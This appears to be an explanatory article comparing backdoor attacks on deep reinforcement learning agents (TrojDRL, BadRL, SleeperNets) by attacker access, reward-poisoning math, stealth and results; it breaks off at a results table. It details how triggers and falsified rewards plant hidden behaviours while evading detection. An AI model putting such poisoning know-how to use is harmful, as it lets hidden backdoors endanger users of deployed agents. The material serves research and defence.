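# Attacker access levels in deep reinforcement learning backdoor attacks

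## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent, and what can an attacker touch during training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Developers use the method to train game players, robots, driving software and trading systems.

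A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a reinforcement learning agent, usually during training. The agent does its job normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in what it observes, and then takes an action the attacker chose in advance. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first training-time attack of this kind, against agents that play Atari games. Later attacks have the same goal but require very different access to the training process. Some need malicious software on the training machine, while others need only a tampered simulator.

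### An Atari game as a reinforcement learning problem

In the early Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on Breakout and six other games from the screen image alone. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console. The emulator's memory holds the full state of the game, including the ball's position and direction and the remaining bricks, but the agent has no access to it. The agent instead receives an observation, which Mnih and colleagues made by converting each screen to grey, reducing it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacking the last four frames. They stacked frames because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Papers on backdoors usually call this processed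 observation the "state", and a "triggered state" is one that carries the trigger.

At each time step the agent picks an action, which in Breakout means moving left, moving right, launching the ball or doing nothing. The emulator applies the action and the game changes to a new state, which is called a transition. The change in score is the reward. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The states, actions, reward function, transition function and discount factor $\gamma$ together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for such tasks.

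The number $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a brick worth one point that breaks three steps from now adds $0.9^3 = 0.729$ to the present return.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ from $s$. The value of an action, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of an action, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state.

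Suppose the ball is falling to the right of the paddle. Moving left or right scores nothing immediately, but moving right has the higher value because moving left loses the ball. The agent learns which moves lead to high returns without being given a list of correct moves, so an attacker who wants it to prefer a different move has to change the returns it expects.

### One cycle of training

In online training the agent produces its own training data by acting. One pass through the cycle runs as follows:

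1. The emulator outputs a screen image, and preprocessing code turns it into the observation $s_t$.
2. The policy network takes in $s_t$, and the agent selects an action $a_t$.
3. The emulator executes $a_t$ and moves the game to its next state.
4. The emulator, or code that the developer wrote, computes the reward $r_t$.
5. The training program writes the observation, action and reward to a buffer.
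6. The learning algorithm reads the buffer and changes the network's weights. The changed network then chooses the next actions.

The fourth step differs between tasks. An Atari emulator keeps the score itself, and Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 before the agent learned from it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet only take in actions and return states. The developer's own code computes the reward from those states.

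Algorithms also differ in how they use the buffer. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which learns only from fresh play. Several copies of the agent each play for $T$ steps with the current policy. For every step the algorithm then estimates the advantage of the action taken:

$$\hat{A}_t = \Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k \; + \; \gamma^{T-t}\, V(s_T)\Big] - V(s_t)$$

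$V$ comes from a network that learns to predict returns. The bracket adds the discounted rewards that followed the action to the predicted return from the last state of the stretch. PPO makes actions with a positive estimate more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. It trains on the same batch several times, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far from its value at the start of the round. Then it collects a new batch with the updated policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lists PPO among the most popular "on-policy" algorithms, which learn from data their current policy has just generated. A falsified record is therefore used in only one round of PPO updates. Within that round, a falsified reward can affect more than one step, because it enters the advantage estimate of every earlier action in the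 same stretch of play.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, of Mnih and colleagues estimates action values and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Now and then it picks a random action instead, so that it keeps trying things out. It stores each observation, action, reward and next observation in a large replay buffer, which in the Atari experiments held the most recent million frames. It then draws small random batches from the buffer and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

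$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Much of this data comes from older versions of the policy. A falsified record can stay in the buffer for a long time and affect many updates. The target also includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so a false value in one state spreads to the states that lead to it. If an attacker makes triggered states look very rewarding, the agent may also change how it plays before it reaches them, which can reveal the attack.

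### The attacker's two aims

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, describe a backdoor attack in two stages: the attacker injects the backdoor while the agent is learning and activates it after deployment. In Breakout, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, used a small checkerboard at the top of the frame as the trigger and "move right" as the target action. They write $\delta(s)$ for state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ for the target action, $\pi^+$ for the policy that comes out of the attacked training and $\pi$ for the policy that the same training would give without an attack. The first aim, attack success, is to maximise

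$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in S}\left[\pi^+(\delta(s), a^+)\right]$$

This is the average probability, over ordinary states with the trigger added, that the agent takes the target action. The formula contains no term for the consequences, so moving right counts as success even where it loses the ball. The second aim, stealth, is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in S}\left[\,\left|V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

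where $M$ is the original, untampered task. The poisoned agent should expect the same return as a clean one from every ordinary state. Stealth in this sense matters because of what the victim can check. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) assumes a user who has only the trained network and the original environment. If that user runs the agent and sees normal scores, the test gives no reason for suspicion.

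In this formulation, the learning algorithm works as designed, but it solves a falsified decision process, $M'$, which the attacker has substituted for the original, $M$. The attacker's level of access determines which parts of $M'$ they can shape.

Other papers adjust the two aims. An agent with continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, will almost never output one exact number, so Rathbun and colleagues, writing about simulators, minimise the expected distance between the agent's action and the target. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, define stealth by how far the poisoned policy's action probabilities diverge from the clean policy's. This is stricter than requiring equal value, because two Breakout agents could clear the bricks in a different order and still have the same value. Kiourti and colleagues add that the clean agent's performance should hardly change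 when the trigger appears, because otherwise the trigger might only be exploiting a weakness that the network already had.

Researchers use three numbers to measure how well an attack meets these aims. *SleeperNets* measures the attack success rate by generating an episode without the trigger, adding the trigger to every observation, and calculating the probability that the agent chooses the target action. Kiourti and colleagues count target actions while the trigger is present and compare the count with that of a clean agent. This comparison is useful in games with few actions, because even a clean agent often chooses the target action, such as moving right in Breakout. Benign return is the total reward the agent earns with no trigger present, and experimenters often divide it by a clean agent's return.

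The formulas average over all states, while both measurements average only over states that the agent visits. An agent that has obeyed the trigger ten times in a row may reach states that never occur in a benign episode, and an attack success rate measured in a benign episode does not cover those states.

The third number is the poisoning rate. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) uses it as an upper bound on the share of training steps in which the attacker may insert the trigger. A rate of 0.1 percent over ten million steps allows 10,000 triggered steps. A higher rate gives the agent more opportunities to learn the backdoor but interferes more with the ordinary task. Because the rate counts only trigger insertions, it can understate how much data an attack changes. The SleeperNets attack, for instance, also rewrites the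 reward of the step before each triggered one.

### Backdoors, policy replacement and test-time attacks

In a policy replacement attack, the attacker makes the agent learn the attacker's policy in every state, with no trigger. For example, a Breakout agent might learn to let every ball drop. Rathbun and colleagues adopted this name in *SleeperNets* because earlier papers called it "poisoning", which also covers backdoors. The attacker changes rewards or actions during training and has no reason to change the observations. An ordinary test will expose the imposed policy if it plays badly, but a backdoored agent passes the same test.

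In some backdoors, the trigger starts a whole policy. Ma and colleagues call these policy-level backdoors and give the example of a car that changes its destination from a school to a hospital. They are still backdoors because the agent behaves normally without the trigger. *SleeperNets* and its successors mostly study action-level attacks, which tie one trigger to one action.

A test-time attacker doesn't interfere with training, but computes small changes to a trained agent's observations that lead it into bad actions. These changes usually have to be tailored to each observation, so the attacker must keep computing new ones while the agent runs and be able to feed them precisely into its sensors. A backdoor attacker does most of the work beforehand and can reuse one fixed pattern, but still needs a way to show that pattern to the deployed agent. A full account of the attacker's access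 therefore has to cover deployment as well as training.

### Where an attacker could read or write

Read access lets an attacker see a quantity during training, and write access lets them change it. The table shows what each means for Breakout and the steps of the training cycle where it applies.

| Access point | Step | Read access | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1, 5 | See the frames the agent receives | Draw the trigger on a frame |
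| Rewards | 4, 5 | See which moves earned points | Change the points for a move |
| Executed actions | 2, 3 | See the move the agent selected | Send a different move to the emulator |
| Stored actions | 5 | See the moves in the buffer | Record a past move as a different one |
| Environment dynamics | 3 | Know how the game responds to a move | Change how it responds |
| Training code and weights | 6 | See the algorithm and the network | Alter the algorithm, or edit or retrain the network |

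Changing the executed action has a different effect from changing the stored action. Suppose the agent selects "left". If the attacker changes the executed action to "right", the paddle moves right and the next frame shows it there. If the attacker changes only the stored action, the paddle has already moved left, and perhaps saved the ball, but the buffer records "right" as the action that led to the result. Rathbun and colleagues note in their paper on inception attacks that an action changed in this second way never occurs in the environment.

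An attacker can change observations and rewards while an episode runs, in an inner-loop attack, or wait until it ends and change the recording, in an outer-loop attack. According to *SleeperNets*, the altered recording then goes into the replay buffer for an algorithm like DQN, or straight into the calculation of the policy update for one like PPO.

An attacker may also have only partial access to one of these quantities. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) considers a mobile robot that combines camera images with readings from other sensors, such as a laser scanner. The attacker can alter a small share of the camera images but cannot change the other sensor readings or the reward function. When an image has been altered, the robot's network receives it alongside true readings from the other sensors.

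The last row of the table covers attackers of very different kinds. TrojDRL excludes this row entirely. Its attacker can change what passes between the agent and the environment, but not the network's architecture or the learning algorithm. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), by contrast, the attacker inserts the backdoor into a policy network that has already finished training. Ma and colleagues also include an attacker who downloads a released agent, trains the backdoor into it and publishes it again, all without access to the original developer's machine.

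### Why read and write access need separate counts

Access to rewards can mean write access or read access. Write access lets an attacker attach a high reward to the target action, while read access lets the attacker see which of the agent's own actions earned high rewards and choose what to falsify accordingly. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun and colleagues, distinguishes the two because a simulator's developer may have neither. If the victim's code computes the reward outside the simulator, the developer cannot see or overwrite it, but can still read every action and write every state that the simulator returns.

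Some attacks also need to read far more data than they change, so a list of what they change understates the access they require. BadRL, a successor to TrojDRL, uses a separately trained network to find the states in which the target action does the most harm. According to *SleeperNets*, training that network requires full access to the victim's task, which an attacker is unlikely to have if the task is proprietary.

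An attacker can influence training without direct access to the victim's actions or rewards. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who supplies a ready-made opponent for the victim to train against. The opponent receives its own observations and makes legal moves. It cannot read the victim's actions directly, so it uses a detector to infer them from changes in the game. It cannot edit the victim's rewards either, but it can start losing on purpose after the victim has done what the attacker wants. Because the opponent is part of the victim's environment, its behavior changes the environment's dynamics and, through them, the victim's rewards. When comparing attacks, Liu and colleagues use different symbols for read and write access and list access during training separately from access at test time, which makes it easier to see which requirement a new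 attack has removed.

### Why reinforcement learning has more access points

Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning gives an attacker many more openings than other kinds of machine learning, because its states, actions and rewards depend on one another over time. A supervised image classifier, by comparison, trains on data with just two parts, images and labels, which usually exist before training begins. An attacker can plant a backdoor by drawing a trigger on some of the images and changing their labels. The attacker can also tamper with the code or the finished model.

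A reinforcement learning agent trains on records of a state, an action and a reward, which Ma and colleagues name as the main difference between poisoning an agent and poisoning a classifier. The records come from a running environment, so an attacker can also target the environment's dynamics. When the agent's policy changes, so do the states it visits and the data it learns from next. An attacker can exploit this, since changing one action alters everything that follows in the episode. But online training keeps producing new data, so the attacker, or code the attacker has planted, must stay in the training loop, whereas someone who poisons a collection of images can upload them and leave. Offline reinforcement learning is closer to training a classifier in this respect because it uses a fixed set of recorded episodes.

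The agent's data also has no label for the correct action. In a classifier's data, an attacker can link the trigger to the target answer just by changing the label. In reinforcement learning, the target action must first appear in the data alongside the trigger, and then it must seem to lead to a better return than the alternatives. TrojDRL's strong attacker can force the agent to take the target action, while its weak attacker can change only observations and rewards, so it has to wait until the agent tries that action.

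## What does control of the agent's actions add to control of observations and rewards?

Control of the agent's actions added very little in the Atari experiments that introduced the distinction between strong and weak attackers. Kiourti and colleagues let both attackers falsify a tiny share of the training steps, and both produced agents that chose the target action 99 to 100 percent of the time while the trigger was on the screen. Results from BadRL, a later attack, suggest that action control matters more when the attacker can falsify even fewer steps.

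### The situations behind the two attackers

In both the 2019 version of TrojDRL (Kiourti et al.) and its 2020 revision, the strong attacker works for an outside company or cloud platform that trains the agent for a client who lacks the computers or the environment for training. The attacker can see the agent's network and change its observations, actions and rewards at every step.

The weak attacker faces a client who runs the learning algorithm on its own machines, but in an environment that the attacker has tampered with or built for the attack. The 2020 version gives a hacked simulator as its example.

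| Attacker | Situation | Can change in a targeted attack | Can change in an untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | An outside company or cloud platform trains the agent | Observations, actions, rewards | Observations, actions (to random ones), rewards |
| Weak | The client trains the agent in an environment that the attacker has altered or built | Observations, rewards | Observations, rewards |

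In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular action. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the agent to play badly.

Outsourcing also gives the strong attacker an advantage unrelated to control of actions, because the client receives a finished agent and never sees the training data. A client who trains in a tampered simulator can watch the run and keep the data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering detect backdoors by searching the training data, so a client who outsourced training cannot use them. They may not help a client who has the data either. When Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering on a backdoored agent, there were too few triggered states to form a separate cluster.

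### How the two targeted attacks work

TrojDRL attacks agents that learn with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. It trains two networks together: the actor is the policy, and the critic learns to predict the value of each state. The trigger in Kiourti and colleagues' 2020 experiments was a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of the screen, where it should not interfere with the game. In symbols,

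$$\delta(s) = (1-m)\circ s + m \circ \Delta$$

where $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel, the mask $m$ is 1 on the trigger's nine pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\Delta$ holds the trigger's colour.

The attacker fixes the triggered steps in advance, at regular intervals. With 20,000 triggered states in 80 million, that is one step in 4,000. At each of these steps, the strong attack runs as follows:

1. The environment produces an observation, and the attacker draws the trigger on it.
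2. The agent selects an action in response to the triggered observation.
3. The attacker replaces that action. At one triggered step the replacement is the target action, at the next it is some other action, and so on in alternation.
4. The environment executes the replacement and produces a reward.
5. The attacker overwrites the reward with +1 if the replacement was the target action and −1 if it was not.
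6. The learning algorithm updates the networks as though the agent had selected the replacement.

Rathbun and colleagues' paper on inception attacks calls the third step forced action manipulation and uses TrojDRL to represent it. The attacker's replacement action has to reach both the environment and the learning algorithm. If only the environment received it, the learning algorithm would credit the reward to the action the agent originally chose. An attacker who hacked the simulator could make it execute any action, but that alone would not give them the powers of TrojDRL's strong attacker.

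The weak attack leaves out the third step. The attacker draws the trigger, lets the agent select an action, and then sets the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. The attacker leaves the trigger in the record even when the agent selects another action, because the attack also needs examples of the wrong action.

In both attacks, the attacker must be present for most of the training run. Kiourti and colleagues found that on Breakout the attack failed when they put all 20,000 triggered states at the beginning, middle or end of training, but succeeded when they spread the same number evenly throughout.

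### Why the attack needs a reward of −1

A3C, like PPO, makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, so a high reward for the target action is not enough. If every action in a triggered state earned a high reward, the critic would learn that triggered states are valuable, and the target action would have no advantage over the others.

A short calculation shows how much the −1 contributes. Let $p$ be the share of triggered steps at which the target action is the one in the record. Let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the rewards for the target action and for other actions, and $F^+$ and $F^-$ the discounted returns that follow each. A critic that has learned the average return in triggered states predicts

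$$V(\delta(s)) = p\,(r^+ + F^+) + (1-p)(r^- + F^-)$$

Subtracting this from the target action's own return, $r^+ + F^+$, gives its advantage:

$$A(\delta(s), a^+) = (1-p)\left[(r^+ - r^-) + (F^+ - F^-)\right]$$

Suppose the target action in Breakout is "move right", and moving right at the wrong moment reduces the agent's later return by 1.5 points. The strong attacker's alternation makes $p$ one half. If the attacker gives a reward of +1 for the target action and 0 for other actions, the advantage is $0.5 \times (1 - 1.5) = -0.25$, and training makes the agent less likely to choose the target action. If the reward for other actions is −1 instead, the advantage becomes $0.5 \times (2 - 1.5) = +0.25$, and training makes the agent more likely to choose it.

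When Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on Breakout, it failed if they rewarded the target action with +1 but did not set the reward for other actions to −1, and succeeded if they did both. The main pseudocode in their 2020 version mistakenly changes the reward only when the action is the target action, although the text and the pseudocode's reward function also assign −1 to the others. A programmer who followed the main pseudocode literally would reproduce the failed attack.

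By the same formula, even rewards of +1 and −1 would not make the target action look better than the alternatives if it reduced later return by more than two points. Forcing the action wouldn't help, because that puts the action into the data without raising its value. TrojDRL probably avoids this problem in Breakout because its triggers are far apart during training. After one wrong move, the agent sees ordinary frames again and can usually recover before the ball arrives, so it loses little return. At test time, the attacker leaves the trigger on, and the wrong moves add up until the agent misses the ball.

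Action control affects $p$ in the formula. The strong attacker sets $p$ to one half and gets 10,000 examples of the target action from 20,000 triggered steps. For the weak attacker, $p$ depends on the agent. An untrained Breakout agent that chooses evenly among four actions would select the target action about a quarter of the time, giving about 5,000 examples. As the agent learns the backdoor, it selects the target action more often, so $p$ rises.

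The weak attack would fail if the agent had almost stopped trying the target action. The advantage of the other actions is $-p\left[(r^+ - r^-) + (F^+ - F^-)\right]$, where $p$ is the probability of the target action. When $p$ is close to 0, so is this advantage, and the −1 rewards no longer push the agent away from its usual choices. Action control is most useful here because the strong attacker can put an action into the data that the agent would never have tried.

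In TrojDRL's untargeted attack, the attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one at each triggered step and always sets the reward to +1. The critic then values triggered states highly whatever the agent does, and the policy learns to act almost at random when it sees the trigger, an outcome that a targeted attacker has to avoid. The attack took between 80,000 and 320,000 triggered states, depending on the game. TrojDRL lists a weak untargeted attacker among its threat models, but its pseudocode for the untargeted attack replaces the action, and it reports no separate results for an attacker who cannot do so.

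### How little action control bought in five Atari games

To measure the damage, Kiourti and colleagues started from a random point in a game and kept the trigger on the screen until the agent lost a life. They call the number of states before the loss the "time to failure". The table gives its mean and standard deviation for agents backdoored by the strong and weak attackers in a targeted attack, and for clean agents that saw the same trigger.

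| Game | Strong attacker | Weak attacker | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 ± 15 | 27 ± 22 | 822 ± 300 |
| Qbert | 34 ± 26 | 35 ± 19 | 570 ± 202 |
| Seaquest | 33 ± 6 | 40 ± 4 | 274 ± 128 |
| Space Invaders | 75 ± 94 | 140 ± 93 | 221 ± 257 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 ± 480 | 483 ± 450 | 664 ± 479 |

The strong attacker's agents failed sooner in every game, but the difference exceeded the spread of the results only in Seaquest, where it was seven states. The two attackers' results were nearly equal in Breakout and Qbert. The Breakout figures could hardly have been lower, because about 20 states pass between hits of the ball and both agents tended to miss the first or second ball after the trigger appeared. The 2019 version's Breakout results were similar, at 24 states for the strong attacker, 26 for the weak one and 723 for the clean agent.

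The gap in Space Invaders, 75 states against 140, is smaller than the standard deviation of either mean, which is more than 90. Kiourti and colleagues do not state how many test runs went into each mean, so a reader cannot calculate how likely such a gap would be by chance. There is also reason to doubt that action control caused it. If both agents take the target action at least 99 percent of the time, they play almost identically while the trigger is on, and most of the difference must come from where in the game the test began and what the game did next.

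In Crazy Climber, the backdoored agents took about as long to fail as the clean one, but they scored far less. While the trigger was on, the clean agent gained 13,870 points on average and both backdoored agents gained none. They had evidently stopped climbing, and an agent that stops climbing takes a while to lose a life. In Qbert, the scores suggest that the strong attacker did more damage. Its agent gained 70 points before failing, compared with 658 for the weak attacker's agent and 7,890 for the clean one. But the weak attacker's figure has a standard deviation of 1,176, so a few long games could account for much of the gap.

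These results show that an attacker who can read actions and write observations and rewards can backdoor an Atari agent without writing actions. Action control may still help in other environments. The Atari games have few actions, nine at most in the examples Kiourti and colleagues show, so an agent that is still learning will try each of them fairly often. An agent with hundreds of possible actions might rarely try the target action, but TrojDRL did not test such an agent.

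Action control also has drawbacks for the attacker. *SleeperNets* argues that attacks which change actions require more access, are easier to detect, and produce more conservative policies. The policies are likely more conservative because the agent actually takes the forced actions. If its moves sometimes go wrong for no visible reason, it does better by avoiding situations where one bad move is fatal. This effect should be slight at TrojDRL's rate of one forced action in 4,000 steps, but it would grow with the poisoning rate.

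### What the weak attacker still has to control

The weak attacker gives up only write access to the agent's actions. It must still see the agent's action at every triggered step to choose between a reward of +1 and −1, and change the reward before the agent learns from it. The strong attacker has less need to read the agent's actions because it sets the action itself.

Altering an Atari emulator gives the weak attacker all the access it needs. The emulator receives each action, draws the screen and keeps the score, so the attacker can read the actions and change the screen and score. Tampering with the robotics simulators MuJoCo or PyBullet would not be enough to carry out the weak attack as TrojDRL describes it, because the victim's own code computes the reward.

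The false rewards must also go unnoticed, which is harder for the weak attacker because the client can monitor the training. The 2019 version of TrojDRL therefore keeps its false rewards within the normal range of −1 to 1. A client who checked only for rewards of unusual size would find nothing, but one who recomputed the score from the game's state could discover the mismatch.

### BadRL and the need to know the task

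Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, kept TrojDRL's distinction between strong and weak attackers. They wanted to poison fewer steps than TrojDRL by choosing the ones where the target action does the most damage. For this they calculate an "attack value" for a state:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger)$$

$Q^*$ is the value of an action under the best possible policy $\pi^*$, and $a^\dagger$ is the target action. In Breakout, suppose the target action is moving right and the ball is about to land to the left of the paddle. If the best move is worth 6 points of future return and moving right is worth 2, the attack value is the difference, 4. When the ball is still at the top of the screen, moving right might be worth 5.9, and the attack value is only 0.1. BadRL draws the trigger only when the attack value is among the highest the attacker has seen so far. It then alternates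 between the target action and others, much as TrojDRL does, and sets the reward to the smallest positive reward that occurs in the task, or to its negative.

The attacker has to estimate $Q^*$ before the victim's training begins, which requires a network that has already learned the same task. Cui and colleagues call their attack "black-box" because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm or the exact rules of the environment. But they also assume that the attacker can use a simulator of the clean environment for as long as necessary. Their example is an attacker who collects driving data with their own car, in areas similar to those where the victim's car will drive. Such an attacker could learn how traffic responds to a car, but not the reward function, in which the victim's developers weigh speed against comfort or the risk of a collision. Without it, the estimated attack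 values might identify the wrong moments to attack. Control of actions is less essential to the attack. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues list it as optional for BadRL.

The attacker also needs this network after deployment, because BadRL's attacker shows the trigger only in states with a high attack value. In Breakout, the attacker triggered about 0.5 percent of the states in a test game. TrojDRL's tests instead keep the trigger on until the agent fails.

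BadRL also requires the victim's policy network or a good substitute, because it uses the network's gradients to tune the trigger to the victim. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the label "black-box". A gradient gives the direction in which training would change the network's weights. The attacker compares the gradients produced by clean and triggered observations, then adjusts the trigger's colours until the two sets share as much information as possible, so that ordinary training reinforces the backdoor instead of erasing it.

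Cui and colleagues tested three versions of the attack. BadRL-S and BadRL-M have a strong attacker, who controls the agent's actions, and BadRL-W has a weak attacker, who doesn't. BadRL-S uses a tuned trigger, and BadRL-M uses one made by hand. They found that BadRL-W had a lower attack success rate, and explain that an attacker without control of actions is less efficient at raising the target action's advantage. They also report that BadRL-S and BadRL-M coped better when the attacker could poison fewer steps. They credit the tuned trigger for this, but BadRL-M doesn't have one. Both versions do have control of the actions, which BadRL-W lacks.

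This agrees with the calculation above. With 20,000 triggered steps, a weak attacker can still get enough examples of the target action even if the agent takes other actions on many of those steps. BadRL poisoned 0.003 percent of the training steps in Breakout, about an eighth of TrojDRL's rate. In a run of 80 million steps, that would be 2,400 poisoned steps, and an agent that tried the target action one time in ten would take it on only 240 of them.

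Action control does not explain BadRL's main result. When Cui and colleagues gave TrojDRL the same tiny budget in Breakout, its attack success rate was 27 percent, compared with 100 percent for BadRL. A variant of BadRL that differed only in how it tuned the trigger scored below 1 percent. In that game, fitting the trigger to the policy network made far more difference than the choice between strong and weak attackers did in TrojDRL.

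### "Strong" and "weak" in different papers

TrojDRL and BadRL both call an attacker "strong" if it can change the agent's actions, but their attackers differ in what they must know. The table compares what each attacker needs for a targeted attack.

| Requirement | TrojDRL, weak | TrojDRL, strong | BadRL, weak | BadRL, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
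| Change rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change actions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Practise on the clean task beforehand | No | No | Yes | Yes |

BadRL's weak attacker therefore needs a simulator to calculate attack values, which even TrojDRL's strong attacker can do without. Someone at a cloud provider might be able to override a trading agent's actions without having a copy of the market simulator to practise on. A competitor with a similar simulator might be able to calculate attack values but have no access to the victim's training.

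The meaning of "black-box" also varies. TrojDRL uses it for the weak attacker, who can access only the environment, while BadRL uses it for both attackers, including one who replaces the agent's actions during training.

*SleeperNets* is another source of confusion. Rathbun and colleagues compare their attack with "TrojDRL-W", which leaves the agent's actions alone, and "BadRL-M", which has a handmade trigger. They chose these versions as less invasive than the originals. In Cui and colleagues' own experiments, however, BadRL-M can override actions and BadRL-W cannot. The SleeperNets attacker never changes an action either and would count as weak by TrojDRL's definition, despite having broken into the machine that trains the agent and being able to read everything on it that the attack needs.

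## Does it matter whether the attacker acts during an episode or after it?

Timing matters because it determines what the attacker knows when choosing a false reward. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun and colleagues) introduced the distinction. An inner-loop attacker, such as TrojDRL's or BadRL's, acts during the episode and has to choose each false reward without knowing what follows, while an outer-loop attacker acts afterward and can read the whole episode first. In the paper's tests, the SleeperNets attack, which is outer-loop, reached 100 percent attack success in all six environments, while two inner-loop attacks did much worse in some of them. But SleeperNets also uses a different reward formula, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from waiting.

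### One episode under both attacks

In Highway Merge, one of the test environments, a car should move left to make room for a vehicle entering the highway. The attacker's target action is to merge right, which can cause a collision. Suppose an episode lasts four steps, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the agent collects these invented rewards:

| Step | Agent's action | True reward | Return from this step on |
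|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Merge left | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Keep lane | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Keep lane | 8 | 8 |

Both attackers choose step 2 for the trigger. Both start from a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for anything else.

The inner-loop attacker draws the trigger before the agent acts. If the agent merges left anyway, the attacker sets the reward to −1 at once, without knowing that the next two steps will bring rewards of 2 and 8. The recorded return for merging left is then $-1 + 0.5 \times 6 = 2$. If the agent had merged right and crashed, the episode would have ended with a return of +1, from the false reward alone. Training therefore favours merging left, and the attack fails in this state.

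The outer-loop attacker waits until step 4 is over and sees that the return from step 3 was 6. The attacker then draws the trigger on the recorded frame of step 2 and sets its reward to $-1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -4$. The later rewards add 3, so merging left now has a return of −1. After a crash there would be no later rewards to subtract, so merging right would keep its return of +1. The target action's return is 2 higher, and this gap would be the same whatever happened later in the episode.

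The agent also observes the trigger and responds to it during an episode only in the inner-loop attack. In the outer-loop attack, the agent merges left in response to an ordinary frame, and the attacker adds the trigger to that frame afterwards.

### How SleeperNets sets the two false rewards

SleeperNets picks random steps from the finished episode $H$ and estimates the value of a state by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it:

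$$\hat{V}(s_t, H) = \sum_{i=t}^{|H|} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

This is the last column of the table above. One episode gives a noisy estimate, but it is correct on average. At each chosen step, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation and changes two rewards:

$$r_t \leftarrow \pm c - \alpha\gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}, H)$$

$$r_{t-1} \leftarrow r_{t-1} + \gamma\left[\hat{V}(s_t, H) - r_t\right]$$

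In the first line, the attacker gives $+c$ if the agent took the target action and $-c$ if it did not. The second term subtracts later rewards so that they don't influence the agent's choice of action. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction subtracted. The example used $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$.

The second line removes the false reward from the return of the step before the trigger and puts the true value of the state in its place. Without this correction, the false −4 would reduce that return from 2.5 to 0.5 and make speeding up in step 1 look like a mistake. An inner-loop attacker can't make the correction in the same way, because the agent receives the reward for step 1 before it acts in step 2.

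As published, however, the second line makes the reward for step 1 too large. It changes that reward to $1 - 0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times 3 = 4.5$, which gives a return of 4 instead of 2.5. The algorithm subtracts only the false reward $r_t$, whereas the theoretical version of the attack subtracts the triggered state's whole value, including what follows it. In the example that value is −1, so the corrected reward would be 3 and the return 2.5. The excess is always $\gamma^2 \hat{V}(s_{t+1}, H)$. It probably does little harm, because it affects few steps and is largest where the agent went on to do well.

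For the theoretical version, Rathbun and colleagues prove that an agent which learns the best policy for the falsified task will always take the target action in triggered states and play optimally everywhere else. They also prove that fixed rewards of $+c$ and $-c$ cannot guarantee this, because for any $c$ they can construct a task in which ignoring the trigger earns more reward than obeying it. In another of their tasks, the agent takes a longer route because each extra step is another chance to meet the trigger and collect $+c$. The longer route earns more reward only if $\gamma$ exceeds one minus the poisoning rate, which is 0.995 at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent.

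These proofs apply to fixed rewards, regardless of when the attacker assigns them. To avoid the first problem without waiting for the episode to end, an inner-loop attacker could train a network to predict the later rewards and subtract the prediction. Rathbun and colleagues did not test such an attack.

### Results in six environments

Rathbun and colleagues attacked agents trained with PPO. They compared SleeperNets with the version of TrojDRL that does not change the agent's actions and the version of BadRL with a handmade trigger. All three attacks used the same trigger and the same limit on the poisoning rate, between 0.005 and 0.5 percent depending on the environment. The table gives each attack's success rate, averaged over three training runs. The figures in brackets are the benign return as a percentage of a clean agent's.

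| Environment | Target action | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
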